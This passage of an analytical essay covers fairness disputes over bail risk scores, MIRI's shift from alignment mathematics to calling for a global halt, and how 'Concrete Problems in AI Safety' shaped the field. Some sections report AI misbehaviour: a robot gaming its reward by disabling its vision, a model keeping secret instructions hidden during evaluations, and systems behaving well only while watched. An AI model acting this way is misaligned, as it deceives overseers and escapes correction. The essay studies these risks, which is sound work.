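| All high-risk labels | 500 | 300 |
| High-risk labels that are wrong | 150 | 90 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 30% | about 13% |

A person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get the high-risk label in group A as in group B. The tool's designers could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep precision equal, but the tool would then miss 70% of group A's reoffenders, compared with 30% of group B's. Or they could set the false positive and false negative rates at 30% in both groups. A high-risk label would then be right 70% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, which Northpointe would call bias.

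In the Broward data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With equal precision and equal miss rates, the formula gives a false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended. Some critics thought ProPublica's threshold for "higher risk", a score above 4, was too low. Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance with the threshold at 7.

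As long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, better engineering cannot produce a score that is fair in both senses, and someone has to choose. The formula cannot settle that choice, because fairness, Chouldechova writes, is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". The choice depends on what a high score leads to. If it leads to 30 more days in jail, harmless people in group A will spend about five days longer there, on average, than harmless people in group B. If it leads to drug treatment or job training, the same gap in false positive rates gives group A more of the help. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and 15 or more times as much as a false alarm, but people who care most about keeping the harmless out of jail will not accept those weights.

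The formula also takes the base rates as given. ProPublica and Chouldechova could count only the offences that the authorities recorded. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, that group's measured base rate rises, and even a score with equal precision for both groups will reflect that difference.

### What judges did in Kentucky

A fair score would still have to affect what judges do. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature made the score a mandatory part of bail decisions and recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants in the low and moderate bands. In the months before the law, 90% of cases fell into those two bands, yet judges had released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them. If judges had followed the recommendation, Kentucky would have nearly stopped using money bail.

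Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, used records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the law. In the first months, the share of people released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, as The Intercept (2020) reports, and by more among those with low or moderate scores. The share who got out of jail before trial, with or without bail, rose much less, presumably because many of those released without bail would have paid it anyway. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased. After allowing for differing trends between regions, Stevenson found that the law did not narrow the racial gap in detention.

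By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial effect had disappeared. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept. They could set bail despite the recommendation without penalty. Stevenson had no comparison group unaffected by the law, so the slow decline could also have had other causes, but the initial jump came too soon after the law to be a coincidence. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) also studied Virginia, where judges consult risk scores in sentencing. As in Kentucky, the scores had little effect on incarceration, and judges differed widely in how they used them.

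The score's predictions may have contributed little to the initial rise. Alex Albright, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, compared defendants with 13 points, for whom the law recommended no money bail, with defendants with 14, for whom it recommended nothing. The law did not change how the score worked, but decisions to set no money bail became 30–40% more common just below the cut-off, where the recommendation applied. McKay reports no change just above it.

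Albright's explanation is that judges can be blamed for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but not for jailing someone who would have come back to court, because nobody can see that mistake. Once the legislature had recommended release, it shared the blame for releases that went wrong. Changing recommendations can also increase detention, as McKay mentions happened in immigration cases.

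### Later trials and overrides

Researchers have since run randomised trials. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) describes one in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges saw the PSA score in some cases and not in others over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. Preliminary data showed little overall effect on judges' decisions.

A trial in four Utah counties found a somewhat larger effect. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from the trial. Utah's judges make the first bail decision without a hearing, using paper files that contain the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal record the judges look up. In about half the cases, chosen at random, they also received the PSA. The published counts imply that judges released about 18% of defendants without cash bail when they did not see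 the score and about 24% when they did. Where the PSA's recommendation was release without bail, judges still demanded cash about 72% of the time when they saw it, compared with about 80% when they did not.

Imai and colleagues have a more basic objection to risk scores. A score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge does not intervene, but the judge needs to know whether intervening would change anything. Some defendants will reoffend, or stay out of trouble, whatever the judge decides. Bail might prevent a crime by another defendant and provoke one by someone else, perhaps a person who loses a job while in jail. A judge may therefore need to make opposite decisions about two people with the same high score.

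*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether judges in a large mid-Atlantic city ignored risk scores only when they knew better, in which case overrides would do no harm. The researchers compared each judge with a hypothetical rule that released the same share of defendants, starting with the lowest scores. Because cases went to judges almost at random, they could estimate how defendants jailed by a strict judge would have behaved if released, using similar defendants whom more lenient judges had let go.

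At the same release rate, defendants' misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests) was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The 10% who beat the algorithm seem to have made good use of facts it did not have, such as a defendant's mental health or ability to pay, and they more often ordered treatment or counselling.

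The less successful judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they overreacted to news from other cases. After one of them heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). In the same summary, these judges, unlike Utah's, mostly overrode the tool to be lenient, rejecting 54% of its recommendations to detain and 12% of its recommendations to release.

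On these figures, a city could reduce misconduct by taking the decision away from most of its judges. Whether it should is a question about law and accountability, which the result doesn't address because it covers only the accuracy of predictions. A risk score is also a weak technological fix by Sarewitz and Nelson's first rule, because so much of what decides whether a defendant goes free lies outside the score.

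### Five traps

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that researchers on fair machine learning had defined their problem too narrowly. A sociotechnical system is one whose behaviour depends on people and organisations as well as machines. Computer scientists are trained to treat a program as a box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore its surroundings. But on this view, fairness is a property of a court system, not of the software inside it. The paper describes five "traps" that come from forgetting this, and many of its examples involve bail.

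Researchers fall into the framing trap when they leave out part of the system that produces the result. A designer might guarantee that, with certain cut-offs, a score will keep racial disparities in treatment below some percentage. That guarantee depends on judges following the cut-offs, but Utah's judges mostly did not follow the recommendation to release.

The portability trap is moving a tool to a setting its designers did not have in mind. Boing Boing (2016) quotes ProPublica's account of a man named Zilly, who went to prison after COMPAS rated him a high risk for violence. On appeal, the tool's creator, Brennan, testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. "I wanted to stay away from the courts," he said, though he had gradually become less opposed to its use there.

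The dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe illustrates the formalism trap, which is mistaking a formula for the whole meaning of fairness. Whether a decision is legal often depends on how it was made. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, even though firing the same person for another reason may be legal and has the same outcome. A Utah defendant might reasonably complain that a judge set bail without hearing from a defence lawyer, and none of Chouldechova's four quantities would reflect that complaint.

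A new tool also changes the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to normal afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Selbst and colleagues also worry about slower changes. Punishment has at least seven recognised purposes, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a risk score measures only the danger of reoffending and may lead judges to give that danger more weight.

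The solutionism trap is the failure to ask whether a tool should be built at all. Since 90% of Kentucky's cases fell into the low and moderate bands, the legislature could have recommended release for nearly everyone without a score. Illinois went further in 2023 and abolished cash bail.

Defenders of the mathematical work can reply that it made a hidden value choice public. Judges had always traded the risk of jailing harmless people against the risk of releasing dangerous ones, but they seldom had to say how much weight they gave each. The scores let outsiders count the errors, and Chouldechova's formula then showed that an engineer could not simply carry out an instruction to "remove the bias". CUNY's teaching case *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* uses the numbers to have students work through the competing definitions of fairness and decide which one a just system should require.

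Selbst and colleagues would accept part of this. They call most individual papers in the field excellent on their own terms, and they do not want to abolish mathematical definitions. They fear that researchers will pick a definition, build it into a tool and let everyone assume the question of fairness is settled, while defendants have little say.

The reply is persuasive about the formula, since watching judges at work would not have revealed the conflict so exactly. But making a choice public does not make courts act on it. Kentucky's legislature publicly chose which defendants should be released without paying bail, and within five years judges had undone more than half of the effect.

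## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: from mathematics to a call for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, describes itself as the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, "as a technical problem". It still thinks the problem is technical, but it no longer expects anyone to solve it before companies build such a system, so it wants governments to stop them.

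### Yudkowsky's early case against relying on politics

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would lead to greater morality. Within about three years, Yudkowsky decided this was wrong and turned the institute towards what he called "Friendly AI", meaning AI that reliably benefits people.

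In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) divided failures in building AI into technical and philosophical ones. In a technical failure, the programmers' code does not do what they think it does. In a philosophical failure, they aim at the wrong thing, so nobody benefits even if the code works. His example of a philosophical failure was a programmer who believes in communism and builds an AI to bring it about. The distinction resembles Gabriel's division between the technical and normative parts of alignment, but Yudkowsky put much more weight on the technical part. He blamed even the communist's error on a lack of technical knowledge, and thought a programmer who knew decision theory would probably not be tempted to write a political system into a machine.

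To illustrate a technical failure, Yudkowsky used a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces and voices and then work to increase it. Yudkowsky asked whether a powerful AI trained this way might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces, if its recogniser counted those as happy. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of the chapter, objecting that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network.

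The chapter also sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money. A majoritarian strategy needs most people to go along, and a unanimous one fails if anybody defects. Yudkowsky preferred local strategies when available, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but far easier than changing politics worldwide. He wrote that stopping a dangerous technology altogether tends to need "an impossible unanimous strategy", and compared relying on one to dealing cards from a deck and hoping never to turn up the ace of clubs.

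He expected the first superintelligence to gain such a lead that its goals would determine everyone's future. In that case, one careful team would be enough, provided it built it first and made no serious mistake.

### Where the word "alignment" came from

By 2014 the institute wanted a more neutral name than "Friendly AI", which made the problem sound like only a matter of giving a machine good values. According to a discussion thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 but had changed to "aligned AI" by 20 November. On 14 November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) warned in *Of myths and moonshine*, an essay on the website Edge, that a machine's goals "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race" (quoted in AI Impacts, *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*).

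It is unclear who first thought of the word. One participant in the thread recalls that Russell suggested it to MIRI before anyone used it publicly. Another asked Russell, who said he had not coined it. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over Russell's "value alignment" because it regarded learning human values as only one part of the problem. The name spread slowly, and another thread, *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, dates its real success to 2018, when a newsletter and then an online forum for researchers adopted it.

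### Trusting a cleverer successor

MIRI released the agenda on 23 December 2014 (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they argue that testing cannot establish this. They cite an experiment in which a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would never have revealed that trick, and a superintelligence could find far stranger ones.

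Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted theory to come first, and took chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a tree of possible moves. No computer could search the whole tree, but the idea let programmers understand why their shortcuts worked. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for intelligence in general. Sarewitz and Nelson's third rule favours research that improves a technical core people already have. By that rule the plan was ambitious, because MIRI was trying to create the core before the technology existed.

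One of the agenda's six topics was "Vingean reflection", or reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the chess computer. Its makers could not predict its moves, because if they could, they would have been as good at chess as it was. But they knew how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

Suppose that an AI, A, takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. A is considering whether to build a cleverer successor, B, that follows the same rule and also uses T. A cannot work out in advance everything B will do. It can try to reason in general terms:

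1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore whatever B does will be safe.

A has to prove the second line within T, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle. For any sentence S, if T proves "if T proves S, then S", then T also proves S. Let S be "pressing the red button is safe". If A can prove in T that T is trustworthy about the button, then T proves that pressing it is safe, whatever the button does. A system that could prove that everything it proves is true would prove every sentence, including the false ones.

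A can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, one that T can prove sound. But that successor would need its own successor to use a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* calls trust in oneself and one's successors "necessary but tricky".

The difficulty lies entirely inside the two programs, so no law or regulator could remove it. Its practical importance is less clear, because today's AI systems are neural networks that do not prove theorems before they act, and the result gives no estimate of how likely such a network is to build a bad successor. A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda* doubted at the time that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capabilities existed, and thought the two "must co-evolve".

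### From research to a halt

In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive soon, and added a programme that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares wrote that this programme had largely failed. He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work.

MIRI announced its new strategy in early 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. GPT-4 and the public's willingness to take the risk of extinction seriously had both impressed some of them more than they expected. Until then they had placed more hope in a technical solution, despite little progress, because the obstacles to a treaty looked so large. Malo Bourgon, the chief executive, still thought policy work was very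 unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse to him.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research remained the institute's greater strength and that it should help develop safety standards. Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the announcement. They thought that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. In 2008 Yudkowsky had rejected the strategy of waiting for enhanced humans because he thought AI would probably come first.

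*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the institute's new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. The institute also closed the team that had continued the mathematical work, as team member Abram Demski reported that August in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier research.

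In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is also the book's main claim, at least for a superintelligence built with anything like current methods. *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die*, a review from the University of Texas's Ethics Unwrapped, objects that the argument depends on too many contingencies. The reviewers considered themselves qualified to assess only the claims about how people have ignored earlier disasters.

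In 2026, MIRI holds that the only reasonable response is to "stop AI development altogether" until someone has solved the alignment problem. So an organisation can hold that alignment is a technical problem and also that governments should stop engineers from developing AI. MIRI wants law and persuasion to allow time for a technological fix, which reverses Weinberg's hope that technological fixes would give law and persuasion time to work.

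### Whether a single chance calls for a treaty

The fullest statement of the argument is MIRI's *The Problem*, which defines the alignment of superintelligence as a set of technical problems. Its case for a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody knows how to direct a superintelligence reliably at the goals its developers intend. Training shapes what a system does, and developers have no way to check which goals it has acquired.
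2. Many of the problems will not appear in weaker, harmless systems, so developers have to solve them on the "first critical try". A serious failure would kill everyone.
3. Therefore nobody should build a superintelligence until researchers have solved the problem.
4. If cautious developers stop, incautious ones can still go ahead, and one is enough to cause the catastrophe.
5. Therefore the world needs an effective ban.

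The difficulty of alignment and the lack of a second try support only the conclusion that nobody should build the system yet. The argument for a treaty also depends on a claim about competition between developers. If ten developers each had an independent 95% chance of getting alignment right, the chance that all ten would succeed would be only about 60%, so good practice at one company would not protect anyone from failures at the others.

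But Yudkowsky also believed in 2008 that there would be only one chance, and he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from it. He reasoned that if the first superintelligence settles the outcome, the other developers do not matter, and the best plan is to fund the most careful team. Since then, he and his colleagues have mostly changed their estimates of how long alignment and superintelligence will take. In a poll in autumn 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until AI with general human-level abilities. *The Problem* suggests that alignment could easily take several generations of researchers. If both estimates are about right, no careful team can win the race, and slowing everyone down is the only option. Someone who expected alignment to take ten years and superintelligence to take fifty could accept the single-chance argument and still prefer to fund research.

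MIRI also considers a well-funded crash programme but rejects it because whoever ran it would have to pick out the few experts able to recognise a deadly proposal, among many with strong incentives to exaggerate the promise of their own ideas. MIRI calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". A decision to end the halt would face the same problem. *The Problem* calls for a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe, but somebody would have to judge when that consensus was real, under pressure from companies and governments eager to start again.

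Yudkowsky had earlier objected that a halt needs unanimous cooperation. MIRI's answer is to control the hardware. Its first priority is an "off switch", which means tracking the relevant computer chips, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agreeing in advance who can order a shutdown. If frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, the countries that control the supply could enforce a ban on those that never signed it. A halt would then be what Yudkowsky calls a majoritarian strategy, which is difficult but not impossible. The ban would become harder to enforce if researchers learned to build equally capable systems with much less hardware.

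A halt would also have to last. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), an agenda from MIRI's governance researchers, says the work needed before a halt could end might take decades. Policies can weaken sooner than that, as when Kentucky's judges undid more than half the effect of a bail law within five years. Those judges were bound only by a recommendation, though, and a ban with inspections would bind governments more tightly.

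### Objections and replies

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes MIRI's call to stop development until alignment has been solved. He objects that this treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. He sees alignment as a continuing task, because people's values change and systems that are safe on their own can do harm together.

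MIRI's narrow definition provides part of a reply. It covers whether developers can direct a superintelligence at all, and if they cannot, nobody will survive to deal with the later problems. Großmann considers a similar defence, that alignment is meant only to prevent catastrophes, and answers that in a complex society nobody can reliably identify the catastrophic risks in advance. His objection does not show that a halt would be a mistake. But if no general guarantee of alignment is possible, as he argues, MIRI's condition for ending the halt might never be met, and governments would need another standard for deciding what to allow.

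Other critics think that developers can learn by trial and error, as carmakers did. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), found that today's systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Developers can therefore study their failures and correct them while the stakes are still limited. (Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.)

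MIRI accepts that this is how developers make current systems work, but doubts that the lessons will carry over. It compares the situation to deciding whether to trust someone with great power. You would learn nothing about their trustworthiness by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. Similarly, a system with no real opportunity to take over may behave well for reasons that disappear once it has one.

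As evidence, MIRI cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions, and the model kept them secret during evaluations. The experiment gives some support to both sides, because the model showed the kind of behaviour MIRI fears, but researchers produced and studied it in a system too weak to do much damage. MIRI responds that early versions of a dangerous skill are clumsy, which leads observers to dismiss the danger.

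At some point a system will be the first one able to take over, and no earlier test can reproduce that situation exactly. How useful the earlier tests are depends on how much that system differs from the one before it. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought that sharp jumps in intelligence were likely, and said that if none came, it should be possible to switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly. If progress came in small steps, each generation of models would give developers useful evidence about the next, which would weaken the argument that they have only one chance. They might learn very little from the systems they had already corrected if the jump were large.

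## “Concrete Problems in AI Safety” and what the field chose to study

Critics of MIRI who want developers to learn by trial and error can point to an early plan for doing so in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper listed five safety problems that its six authors thought machine-learning researchers could start experimenting on at once. The authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. They included Paul Christiano, who published his definition of alignment two years later, and Dario Amodei, who went on to co-found Anthropic.

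*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) calls the paper a landmark, and researchers who survey the field still use it as a starting point. That makes it a good test of whether the technical framing changed what people studied, because we can compare the paper's 2016 list of problems with what researchers published afterward.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is about accidents, meaning cases where a system designed for a task produces harmful results that its designer did not expect. Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by what went wrong in the design. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, be unable to check the right objective often enough, or have a good objective but a poor learning process. The paper illustrates each problem with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

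| Problem | What goes wrong | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that way is faster |
| Reward hacking | A trick satisfies the objective | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check the system's choices often enough | Throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
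| Safe exploration | The system tries something disastrous while learning | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The system works in conditions unlike those of its training | Wash an office pet with soap |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its approach in its discussion of side effects. A designer could penalise a robot for breaking a vase, but an office contains too many breakable things to list. A more general method is to penalise any difference between the room's present state and its state when the robot started. Such a robot would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But if the robot is carrying a heavy box, suddenly doing nothing may cause harm.

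Another idea is to limit the robot's empowerment, a measure from information theory. Roughly, it counts how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. A button that cuts off power to a million homes counts for only one bit on this measure, because the agent can only press it or leave it alone. A penalty on empowerment could also lead a robot to smash the vase to remove the option of smashing it later.

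People can work on such puzzles without having a view about superintelligence, which probably helped make safety respectable among machine-learning researchers. Public discussion of AI accidents had mostly been about extreme scenarios, which Amodei and colleagues thought led to needlessly speculative arguments. They called MIRI's work more philosophical than their own. They used ordinary machine-learning vocabulary and proposed experiments for each problem. For example, someone could train a speech recogniser on a standard data set and test whether its confidence scores stay accurate on noisy or accented speech.

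For safe exploration, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested a set of toy environments with different traps, which could serve as a benchmark for comparing systems. In 2017, researchers at DeepMind released such a set, the AI Safety Gridworlds. In one task, an agent has to reach a location without changing its surroundings in a way it cannot undo.

This was a promising way to set up a problem by Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. A benchmark gives people a clear criterion of success, and existing learning methods provide a standard core to improve. Accidents meet the rule about cause and effect only to the extent that their causes lie inside the system. Amodei and colleagues named privacy, fairness, security, misuse, transparency and policy as related problems and supported work on them, but left them out of the five.

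### The same headings beside real failures

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) describes real failures for each of three of the original paper's five problems.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited" discusses two fatal car crashes under safe exploration. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing the road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her, and the test driver was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review test drivers' behaviour but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, Tesla's Autopilot did not distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have taken over but relied too much on the system. Investigators found that Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention, through the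 steering wheel, did not keep them engaged.

Raji and Dobbe conclude that the main cause in both cases was people's failure to engage with the safety features, not how the features worked. This is a little too strong, since software that recognised the pedestrian and the truck could also have prevented the deaths. But both companies were in effect testing unfinished software on public roads and could expect it to fail sometimes, so whether anyone died depended on the people who were supposed to catch the failures.

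Raji and Dobbe's example of a side effect is the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve the company's film recommendations. It exposed subscribers' private records, and Netflix cancelled the contest after a lawsuit. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have cancelled it if American law protected video records less strongly. By the 2016 definition this may not be an accident, because the harm came from the company's decision to release the data and not from its software's behavior. A classification of accidents leaves out harms that a company knowingly imposes on other people.

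For scalable oversight they chose the example of a tool based on IBM's Watson, on which the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented Watson from using patient records, so its advice came from official guidelines and journal articles. It also adapted badly to new findings. When regulators approved one cancer drug on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer, doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients. IBM did better with a version for genetics, where the data are structured and consistently recorded.

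Raji and Dobbe found that the problem categories in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) left out ordinary engineering mistakes, such as errors in building, integrating and maintaining a system. Nobody had tested the categories against enough real cases. Under these categories, safety also depended on the designer's intentions, so the people affected by a system had no way to object.

They picked their cases to match the headings, so the paper cannot show how often institutions matter more than software. Its criticism also applies more to anyone who treated the five headings as all of AI safety than to Amodei and colleagues, who openly set many of these matters aside.

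### Counting papers

Whether people did take them that way depends partly on what counts as safety research. The simplest definition is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about safety. Anyone measuring the field has therefore had to choose their own definition.

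In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed research published up to November 2023. They searched two academic indexes for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed references from 11 influential papers, including *Concrete Problems*. This gave 2,783 candidates, which they narrowed to 383 and sorted into eight groups by the type of risk addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, for example in classifiers that fail when some of their training data are mislabelled. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the few papers about human extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs with the older engineering tradition of making aircraft and power stations safe.

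Their method influenced this result. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data. They also excluded papers specific to one application, which may have removed studies of systems in use. They left out most preprints, as well as the online forums where people discuss extinction most often. The number of papers grew from 2016, the year *Concrete Problems* appeared, but Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh attribute part of the growth to the spread of deep learning.

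Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), while ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%.

Of the 2,182 safety papers, 35% were on interpretability, or working out what happens inside a model. Another 19% were on red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and 18% were on alignment training. Only 28 papers, just over 1%, were about governance, policy, forecasting or AI welfare. About 94% of safety papers used automated measurements, compared with 69% of ethics papers. About 1% of safety papers studied people, 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems, and 0.4% audited a system, compared with between 5% and 11% of ethics papers in each case.

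Silva used a narrow definition of safety, based on the frameworks of leading AI companies, and counted most work on social bias as ethics. As Silva acknowledges, these definitions produce part of the contrast between safety and ethics papers. A third of the ethics papers also came from specialist ethics conferences, which may be more open to studies of people. When Silva had a second language model repeat the coding, the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether a paper's safety or ethics aim was important enough to count, though much of that agreement could be due to chance. Coding errors are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise in safety's share of papers, but the count doesn't show why researchers chose the work they published.

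### Two communities

Safety and ethics researchers also rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, filtered about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model, to select 6,442 papers, and mapped co-authorship among authors with at least two of them. By their measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same camp, significantly more than expected by chance.

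Some of Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker than they look. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics, which they take as a sign that the link between the fields is fragile. But when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of the concentration comes from how AI researchers collaborate in general. Their classification also puts 51% of authors in the network in a mixed category, because their papers used keywords from both lists. There is better evidence that chains between the camps are longer, since five steps of co-authorship connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random.

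The safety keywords came from surveys organised around the five problems of 2016, so the study's definition of safety came partly from the framing whose influence is in question. The study also cannot show whether the framing or the separation between the two groups came first. The technical framing may have kept the groups apart, or people with different training may have formed separate groups and then described the problem differently.

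### Where the people and money went

Counting conference papers exaggerates how technical the field is. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis*, a page on a wiki about AI risk, estimates that the field had about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 in technical work and 500 in other work. Technical staff had been growing by 21% a year and the others by 30%. At those rates, non-technical staff would be the majority within about three years. The wiki relies on other people's estimates, and the non-technical group may include many people who do no research. Even so, nearly half of the field's workers hardly appear in Silva's count, probably because few people who work on policy publish at machine-learning conferences.

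According to the same wiki, philanthropic funding was $110–130 million in 2024. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national AI safety institutes opened, and that safety start-ups have raised about $268 million from investors. It also finds that funding and research attention seldom coincide. Interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its grants of roughly $1 million would predict, while governance received funding before it produced many publications.

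This counts against the idea that researchers did technical work simply because philanthropists paid for it. But the grant figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own researchers, which can include large interpretability teams. We also can't tell from the figures whether donors followed researchers' interests or tried to change them.

### How a framing could become an agenda

A framing can affect research only if it changes what individual researchers find worth doing. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) looked for such influences in web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research itself, and prize competitions. They describe a community with shared values and its own ways of producing knowledge, built on ideas from effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. A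 typical member might be a computer science student who joins a reading group, follows the forums, takes career advice and ends up at an AI company. In 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX's Future Fund gave this community large sums before FTX went bankrupt.

Their account shows how ideas about what matters can spread from a forum to a company's research team. It deliberately leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics, so it cannot show what the same students would have studied otherwise. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that by working outside universities, these researchers avoided some of academia's burdens but may also have lost some of its strengths.

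Training programmes may also have influenced what the field studies. According to EA Crux Project, about 37% of people in a 2022 group from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, went on to work in the field full-time. The project lists a training system designed too much for researchers as the main bottleneck, which is some evidence that the programmes favour research over other kinds of work. But people who enrol are already interested, so the 37% doesn't measure how many of them the course persuaded.

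Companies' safety policies may also influence what the field studies. Silva points out that most of these policies set limits for help with weapons or cyberattacks and for loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. Silva argues that the policies determine which tests people build, and that the tests affect which research gets funded and published. This is plausible, but Silva's data offer little support for it. Only 11 of the 2,182 safety papers were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, the kind of test the policies call for most directly. Companies may do this work themselves and publish it elsewhere.

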